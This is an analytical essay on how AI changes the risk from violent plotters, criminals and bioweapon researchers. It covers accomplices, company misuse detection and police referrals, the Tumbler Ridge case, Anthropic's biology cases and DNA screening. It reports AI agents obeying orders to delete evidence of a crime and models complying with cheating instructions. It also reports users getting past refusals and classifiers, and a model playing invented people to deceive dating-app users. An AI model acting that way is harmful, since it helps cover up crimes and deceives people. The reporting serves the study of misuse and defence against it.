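Buyers can hire criminals instead of learning the skills themselves. The ransomware that Anthropic found on sale in 2025 cost $400 to $1,200. In *AI Security 2026*, the security company Sophos describes a busy labour market on the criminal forums it monitors. A recruiter who used to hire programmers and call-centre staff for fraud has advertised for someone skilled at instructing AI models. Sellers offer customer-reviewed bots that make fraudulent phone calls. Some forum members dismiss AI, while others worry that it will take their work, especially writing malicious software. Their worry suggests that criminals already see AI as a cheaper substitute for some hired help.

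AI can't replace people who supply physical things. Sophos investigated an investment fraud in which several people, each playing a different character, befriended a British victim in group chats over several months. When the victim mentioned having almost £20,000 in cash at home, the gang sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours. AI agents could probably play all the characters, but the gang would still need the courier, whom the police could arrest and question.

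Anyone who hires a criminal also has to trust a stranger. A French far-right extremist who went to Ukraine in 2015 offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers and explosives. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border. The buyer had planned 15 attacks. Even the best AI system could not have sold him the weapons, so he would still have needed to approach someone.

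Sophos found that sellers on the criminal market also offer access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok through accounts that are not the buyer's own. This makes it harder for the AI company to identify the buyer, but the buyer must again rely on a stranger who might cheat or report them.

### How other people expose a plot

Accomplices can supply almost anything, often for free, but everyone who hears of a plan can refuse to help, warn somebody or turn out to be an informant. The risk that at least one of them does so grows with their number, just as the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attackers. If each person had a hypothetical 10% chance of reporting the plan, the risk of at least one report would be 41% after telling five people and 65% after telling ten.

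People who unknowingly help with a plot sometimes report it. Security Magazine describes how staff at an electronics shop alerted the authorities when a customer wanted to copy a video of men training with weapons. The men were planning to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In another case, a chemical supplier and a freight company separately reported a former student in Texas over a suspicious order. Software can now copy a video without anyone else watching it, but buying a chemical still involves a supplier.

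*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,400 ideologically motivated crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021, and recorded how the police first learned of the ones they stopped. The table covers plots to kill or injure at least four people.

| How police learned of the plot | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|
| Tip from the community | 33.0% |
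| Informant or undercover agent | 24.8% |
| Separate criminal investigation | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
| Tip from family or friends | 9.6% |
| Member of the plot | 4.3% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% |
| Tip from a bank | 0.2% |

Other people exposed about 72% of these plots, but most of those who sent in tips were bystanders or relatives. Only informants, undercover agents and members of the plot were in a position to be accomplices, and they account for 29%.

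That gives a rough limit on how much a plotter could gain by using AI instead of accomplices. Police foiled 63.8% of all mass-casualty plots, so that 29% of foiled plots was about 18.6% of all plots. If those plots had all escaped detection, the share that police failed to stop would have risen from 36.2% to 54.8%, or by about half.

This is probably too high, because police might have discovered some of the plots in another way, and others might have come to nothing without an undercover agent. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes 12 plots that police knew about from an early stage but stopped only at the last moment. In most of them, undercover officers had supplied weapons that didn't work.

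### Are people who act alone harder to stop?

Communication between conspirators often alerts the authorities, according to The American Prospect's report on *Building on Clues*, an Institute for Homeland Security Solutions study of 86 American plots. START found support for this among 121 jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017. Police discovered more than half of them when the plotters first communicated their intentions. "True lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and met no one they took for a fellow believer, were behind only 14% of the plots, but 63% of their plots had some success, compared with about 21% of plots overall.

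Part of that gap comes from how "lone wolf" was defined. Two thirds of the plots involved only one plotter, but a man who plotted alone and then confided in an undercover officer did not count as a lone wolf. The category therefore leaves out many of the people informants caught, which makes the success rate of lone wolves look higher.

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) found the opposite in American plots of all ideologies from 1980 to 2015. People acting alone at least partly succeeded in 50% of cases, groups of two or three in 61% and larger groups in 73%. The researchers suggest that several people can share the preparation, so each attracts less attention, but they call this largely conjecture. The mix of crimes may also matter. Environmental extremists were behind 126 of the 504 plots, and such groups more often attack property, which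 Jensen and colleagues found much easier than killing people.

Jensen and colleagues controlled for the target, the weapon and the difficulty of each violent plot, and found no clear effect of acting alone. How the plotter came to know the others did matter. Each existing tie to another extremist raised the odds of carrying out an attack by 26%, while recruiting people for the plot cut them by 82%. Recruiting would therefore reduce a 30% chance of carrying out an attack to about 7%. Neither effect was clear when they counted only attacks that achieved their aim, so both are uncertain. Both are plausible, though, because a plotter already knows whether to trust an old friend but takes a risk with every new recruit.

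An AI agent can give a malicious user some of the practical help a friend could, without the user having to recruit anyone. Users who have nobody to ask gain the most from this.

That person may still reveal the plan. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* examined 170 people who carried out such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 (46.5%) had told someone they meant to do harm, usually in person. An attacker with a gun often needs no help, so many of those 79 presumably had a reason to talk other than getting help. AI would not remove that reason, but a lonely person might confide in a chatbot instead of a classmate or a brother, and then no one would be in a position to report the plan. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

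### Help without a witness

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI lets someone work through a plan and improve it without telling anyone, which combines two advantages that used to be incompatible. A human mentor can adapt advice to the plotter's situation, but any conversation might reach an informant. Reading a manual avoids that risk, but a manual can't adapt. If they are right, AI help differs in kind from search engines and hired criminals, because neither offered both adaptable advice and secrecy.

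Human helpers also have consciences. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the results of die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. AI models then carried out the instructions, as did other people in return for a bonus. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary. In a similar game about tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues think that people refuse because cheating makes them feel dishonest, and that machines don't have this feeling.

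The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how models would respond to requests for help with killing. The best safeguard in the experiment was an explicit ban on cheating, added to the user's own message, but a malicious user running a private model could leave it out.

More recent models vary widely in whether they obey orders to help cover up a crime. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in a fictional company where the boss had injured an employee who discovered fraud. The boss then told the AI agent to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. The agents did so in 105 of 160 runs. Two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic never did, and GPT-5.2, one of these four, tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

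An AI system can refuse a request and even alert others, as a person can, but a refusal protects the public much less if nobody else hears about it. Someone who asked 16 people to cover up a violent crime would run a high risk that one of them called the police, whereas a user can try 16 models in an afternoon and keep the one that complies.

Training a model to refuse to take part in wrongdoing doesn't necessarily make it report the wrongdoing. In simulations described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), at least 99% of AI agents working as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training tested. The rate at which they reported it to others fell and later recovered. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that society should protect whistleblowing by AI agents and perhaps require it. If AI agents had a reliable way to report misuse, a criminal renting a model would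 face a risk more like that of using a human accomplice, who might report the crime at any time.

For now, a company that hosts a model can still refuse requests, keep records and go to the police. The secrecy that Kempkey and colleagues describe is therefore nearly complete only when the user runs an open-weight model on a private machine. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026. That count doesn't measure how many could help with a serious attack, but CSIS thinks the newest are probably not far behind the large companies' models. Even a user with one of these models would lose that secrecy when they contacted a supplier.

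### The case for continuity

CSIS expects AI to reinforce existing trends, such as decentralisation and violence by lone actors, rather than create new forms of terrorism. START found that the share of American plots by one person had been rising since the mid-1990s, well before chatbots.

Terrorist groups also have good reasons to avoid new methods. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and can lead the police to its members. According to CSIS, guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and dependable. Terrorists usually adopt technology that is already common, as the Islamic State did with social media. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and AI can't remove those problems. Governments can also use AI to sort through messages, purchases and travel records.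 CSIS therefore expects a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and considers the overall change "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Sophos reached a similar conclusion about computer crime, using data from more than 625,000 customers. In May 2026 it found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malicious software and test it against security products. The methods were familiar, but the agents did weeks of work in days. The attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Sophos describes evidence of entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent".

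Sophos acknowledges that it usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than it can show. This limitation casts less doubt on its finding about types of attack, because investigators could see that a type was new even if they couldn't detect the AI behind it.

The argument from caution is less convincing for lone actors, who have no organisation to protect. CSIS itself sees a bigger danger of biological attacks from cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Such people have less reason to prefer methods that have worked before, though they would still face the practical difficulties.

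### When speed and cost change what is possible

An old type of harm can become far more dangerous when more people can cause it, so a weapon can be distinctive without causing a new type of harm. People had been bombing with gunpowder for centuries before dynamite. In *Power to the People* (2020), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin treats dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle as precedents for today's technologies because both were cheap and simple enough to spread widely among rebels and terrorists. Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argue in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that computer networks, biotechnology and drones give individuals a power to attack that once belonged mainly to states, but also spread the means of defence.

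A better test is whether the change in speed or cost lets someone succeed who would otherwise have failed or never tried. In computer crime it often does. If a company takes ten days to install a repair, an attacker who needs three weeks to exploit the flaw will be too late, but would get in if the work took only three days. In June 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency cut the time allowed for repairing the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. Almost immediately afterward, attackers exploited a flaw within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it. Lower costs, such as about $50 a breach, have a similar effect when they make small victims worth attacking.

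Physical attacks seldom depend on a race of this kind, but a shorter preparation gives other people less time to notice. In START's 2016 study, 83% of plots with up to three weeks of known preparation succeeded at least partly, compared with 60% of those that took more than four months. The quick plots may have been easier. The number of preparatory acts made a bigger difference. Plots with at most two known acts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 24% for those with more than ten. AI can save a plotter many hours of reading and planning, but those hours attract little attention. Buying materials, renting a room and visiting the target are more likely to make somebody suspicious, and a lone actor still has to do all of them in person.

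## Finding a few malicious users among a billion

Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot has no accomplice who might talk. But unless the model runs on a private machine, the company that provides it usually has a record of the planning and could act on it. That record is hard to find among those of a billion other people.

Finding these malicious users is possible only because so many people use copies of the same few models. People used to take their questions to millions of different librarians, chemists and programmers, and nobody could have watched all those conversations. Today one company may serve hundreds of millions of people. Its staff can look for patterns across these users, and when they find a new kind of misuse, they can change the safeguards on every copy at once. Anthropic argues that AI companies are learning things about real-world threats that even governments don't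 know. The drawback of using the same models is that any gap in the safeguards is also present in every copy.

### What companies do about misuse

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running them. But determined users often get past these refusals, as the low-skilled hacker who broke into 14 companies did.

Companies therefore add classifiers to check the traffic. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that these account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. He worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money.

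How much a classifier should block depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it concentrated on stopping novices from making known weapons. It can't give the same assurance about its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions, which also cover a lot of biology with peaceful uses.

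Companies also ban accounts, but the people behind them can come back. One group that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days.

Another approach is verified access, in which professionals prove who they are and get a model with fewer restrictions. The company can then be strict with everyone else without stopping legitimate research. This works best against outsiders, since an insider like Bruce Ivins would presumably have qualified. It might also exclude a self-taught scientist with a harmless project.

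### A million false alarms

Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning to kill many people, and a company's detector flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 99 of the 100, but it would also flag about a million other users. Only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be dangerous.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

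Here b is the base rate, the share of all users who are dangerous. The detector catches a share s of the dangerous users and wrongly flags a share f of the others. In the example, b is one in ten million, and the result is low because b is much smaller than f.

A better detector would help little unless it made fewer false alarms, because raising the detection rate s from 99% to 100% would catch only one more person. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the false alarm rate f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in ten million. It is hard to imagine any program judging people that reliably from what they type.

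The example also counts each user once, while a real detector has to check every message. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. If a detector wrongly flagged one query in a million, it would raise more than 2,500 false alarms a day, or over 900,000 a year.

More common crimes are easier to find. If 100,000 of the billion users were committing fraud, the same detector would flag 99,000 of them along with a million innocent people, and about 9% of the flags would be right. Companies should therefore find fraudsters and hackers more easily than would-be mass killers. This may be one reason the public record of banned accounts, including the 832 that Anthropic analysed, is so much fuller for computer crime.

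Whether a million false alarms a year are acceptable depends on what the company does with them. A detector can easily be good enough for blocking answers but useless for reporting people to the police. If the company only blocks an answer, a million people a year have to look something up elsewhere. If it sends their names to the police, officers may visit a million innocent people.

### A second look, and its price

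Most companies that report users have people read the flagged conversations first. OpenAI described such a process in August 2025. When a user seems to be planning to harm others, its software sends the user's conversations to a small team, which can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police.

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users they see and clear 99% of the others. Investigators with access to outside information then check the remaining cases with the same accuracy.

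| Stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Other users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reviewers | 89 | About 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Investigators | 80 | About 100 | 44% |

Two rounds of checking make an otherwise unusable list useful, but they also wrongly clear another 19 dangerous people. A large company can afford the labour. At ten minutes each, a million reviews take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 95 people.

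The larger harm is to privacy. Strangers would read the conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong, and many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. Investigators would then look into the lives of 10,000 of them.

The table also assumes that each round catches mistakes the previous one missed. A novelist's massacre scene may alarm a human reader for the same reason it set off the software. If reviewers cleared only 90% of the false alarms, about 100,000 innocent users would remain, and only one flag in 1,100 would be right. Reviewers who see only the text the detector saw will catch fewer of its mistakes than reviewers who know something else about the person, such as a history of violence or a relative's fears. The police and the family may know these things, but the company usually doesn't.

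### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Mother Jones describes events that the Wall Street Journal first reported and OpenAI later confirmed. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged extensive activity in which the user described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned the account. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

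British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. It matters because overruling reviewers who had studied the case would be harder to defend than settling a disagreement among the reviewers.

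What the user wrote is also in dispute. OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations. A week after the lawsuit, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Helping to plan the attack would be a separate failure from staying silent, and OpenAI could be responsible for only one of them.

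OpenAI therefore knew months in advance that this user was preoccupied with gun violence, and thought the preoccupation serious enough to discuss calling the police. Nothing made public so far shows that OpenAI knew of a target or a date.

The police knew other things. They had gone to the home in 2023 after the teenager started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there, which were later returned. (The attacker used different ones.) The teenager had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Together, the two sets of facts might have been much more alarming than either alone. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a flag that has passed human review means a 1 in 113 chance of an attack, and that a police record like this one is 20 times as common among attackers as among other flagged users. The chance would then rise to about 15%.

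One telephone call could have prevented the attack, as the province argues, but police already knew about the fire, the guns and the family and had not prevented it. Mother Jones concludes that it is difficult to know whether a call would have made a difference. Banning the user was probably the worst of the available choices, because OpenAI could no longer see what the user was doing and nobody who could have helped was told. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the company was trying to limit its corporate risk.

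### When to tell the police

OpenAI changed its rules after the attack. It told the Canadian government in late February that it would now report an account like this one. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI reports the account, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help to judge difficult cases.

In a later case in Florida, a report to the authorities worked. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff, whose officers checked on the woman. She had saved many threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years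 of probation.

This case was easier than Tumbler Ridge because the man had named a victim and a deadline, so it would probably have met the old threshold too. The woman's screenshots then gave the police evidence that OpenAI didn't have. When a user writes about shooting people in general, the police have no intended victim to warn or question, only the user.

How likely should an attack be before a company makes the call? Suppose people agree that preventing one mass killing is worth 1,000 unnecessary police visits, and that police stop half of the attackers they hear about. If p is the chance that the user is dangerous, a report does more good than harm when

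p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1 − p

which means that p has to be above one in 501, or about 0.2%. In the earlier example, a flag from the detector alone falls far short of this, while a flag that human reviewers have confirmed passes easily, at one in 113. Most people would not call a 0.2% risk "credible and imminent". The calculation therefore favours a much lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025.

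It also implies that more than 99% of the people the police visited would be innocent. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often responded badly to accurate reports. Officers who receive 10,000 reports a year and find nothing in nearly all of them will take the next one less seriously. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have persuaded them to get help. OpenAI gives privacy as its reason for not reporting users who might harm only themselves.

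A company could also pass a case to threat assessors, who can talk to a school or a family and gather more information before anyone sends an officer. Threat assessors already do this when a teacher or colleague reports a concern. Involving them would address the main weakness of the present system, which is that people who know only what a user typed decide what happens next.

Reports to law enforcement are rare. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is about one for every four million of its more than 800 million users. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many cases its staff reviewed and how many of the reports proved justified. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. It is also tightening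 what ChatGPT will say about weapons and past mass attacks. Teenagers will lose access to practical details about weapons even if they show no violent intent, while other limits apply to all ages, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Such limits on content avoid the need to judge people, but they also block some who are merely curious.

Anthropic has been less open about its threshold for reporting users to the police. The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company reported two users' conversations within six weeks, one of them about an alleged threat to its chief executive. According to Brinsa, it has published no standard for making such reports.

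### What the law requires of AI companies

Canada has gone furthest in responding to the shooting, though it has not yet passed a law. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) quotes a safety advocate who thinks the bill's effect depends on details that are not yet settled. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija found it unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

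California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law sets a rule for when a company must report a threatening user to the police.

Safeguards against biological misuse are mostly voluntary at the federal level in the United States. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier that screens for dangerous biology or to publish its findings. She quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credits Anthropic for doing both but considers the lack of any government requirement the more serious news.

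### Five cases that Anthropic could not settle

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and stressed that it was not accusing anyone of intending harm.

| Research | Peaceful use | Reason for concern | What the classifier did |
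|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Vaccines and treatments | Aimed to enhance the virus, at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu in mammals | Recognising dangerous natural strains early | Could create such a strain | Left only the weakest models available |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Weakening a virus | The same knowledge could strengthen one | Allowed it |
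| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some venoms paralyse | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins | Medicines | The scientist wanted progress reports kept vague | Mostly allowed it |

Every row has a plausible innocent explanation. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all of the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The United States military also funds research on infectious diseases, to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence about the country, but a request to a chatbot contains little of this information.

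The scientists had also hidden where they were, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries. That could be a sign of a secret programme, or equally of an ambitious researcher who wants the better tools that colleagues abroad have. In the venom and toxin cases, the company could establish where the users were but not what they wanted, and it says it banned them for evading its regional rules.

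Even a full and honest answer from the scientist might not settle the matter. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them otherwise.

The classifier blocked one project and restricted another, so Gounder's summary, that Anthropic blocked five concerning chats, is too generous to it. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. When Claude refused requests from the chikungunya group, the group sent them to another company's model. Even a successful block may therefore only have moved the work elsewhere, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the other model answered. The bird flu case is more encouraging. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with two old,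 weak models, and Anthropic estimates that most of the models' help was clerical.

All five cases involved working scientists, several with state backing, but Anthropic designed this classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Novices may be easier to stop, because they have no professional reason to ask, and Anthropic observes that people who openly state a malicious aim are usually not very sophisticated. So although the five cases are good evidence that a classifier can't tell legitimate experts from malicious ones, they are weak evidence about how well it stops someone like the "disturbed loner" whom Amodei fears most.

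### Can a model know what its help is for?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the text may be the same in both cases. The harm depends on who sends the email, to whom and why, and the request may include none of this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for anything bad. They would put most defences where the harm would occur, such as spam filters and browser warnings against fraudulent email.

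Another of Anthropic's cases from 2026 fits this description closely. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. The users believed they were talking to humans. The instructions given to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

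The model has access to only one conversation, but the company that runs it can also see the account's history, payments and links to other accounts. Anthropic uncovered the dating network by looking across accounts. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that a classifier can't identify intent in highly technical fields, but concludes that the company should collect the missing context itself. It wants to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified users, and to keep enough data to notice misuse later. That would restore some of the context but further reduce privacy, since the company would know its users' names and employers as well as their questions.

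Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for requests that many people make for good reasons, such as writing an email or fixing a program. It is weaker where hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the answer, because a company can refuse everyone without judging anyone's motives. The argument also assumes a workable defence at a later stage, such as spam filters against fraudulent email. Amodei doubts that anything comparable exists for a disease after its release.

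### Users whom no company can see

All of these safeguards require the model to run on the developer's or a partner's computers, so nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues report that further training has already stripped the safeguards from some published models. Developers can leave dangerous data out of the original training, but researchers have shown that further training can restore some of the missing ability.

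Stolen accounts also hide users, because the records then point to the paying customer.

If 30 of the 100 dangerous users in the earlier example escaped monitoring by running a model privately, the detector would catch 69 instead of 99. Those 30 would tend to be the more careful and technically able users, so they might account for more than 30% of the danger. An impulsive teenager will probably keep using an ordinary chatbot. Monitoring therefore protects most against disturbed people who act without much preparation, and least against a patient attacker with a good computer.

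Malicious users who run models privately still need one that is good enough. If the best published models remain some months behind those that companies rent out, safeguards on the leading models create a delay of that length, which helps only if people use it to build other defences.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The best-developed control outside the model is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers rarely make DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is before filling it. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical thing. Screening applies equally whether the customer got the design from a rented model, a private one or a textbook.

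Screening also has a better base rate. Suppose a million people order DNA in a year and ten are malicious. A screen as accurate as the detector in the earlier example would catch all or nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about one flag in 100 would be correct, compared with one in 10,000 in that example. Each flagged customer has also asked for a specific item and can usually name a laboratory for the supplier to call.

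American policy on screening synthetic DNA developed slowly. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s that suppliers could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The White House issued the first rules with real penalties on 5 November 2026.

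The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new US rules for screening DNA orders. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the government's standards institute has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. Offenders can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

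The policy works through research grants, so a private company or an individual without federal money can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. A lone actor is very unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy would be more likely to stop someone like Ivins, who worked inside the system, than an outsider using a chatbot. A future president could also revise it.

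Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. H.R. 10197 was still in committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June, alongside American DNA manufacturers and national security experts from both parties. Responsible manufacturers have a commercial interest in such a law because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. AI companies may like it because it puts part of the burden on another industry, but that is not a reason to oppose it.

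An American law would not bind foreign suppliers that sell only outside the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign firms may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. Screening methods also have to keep improving, because a list of known dangerous sequences is a poor guide to new ones.

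DNA screening covers only attacks that need synthetic DNA. It would not have stopped Kaczynski's bombings or the sarin attack in Tokyo, for which the comparable controls are on the sale of explosives and chemicals. It also doesn't affect hackers, because they don't have to order anything.
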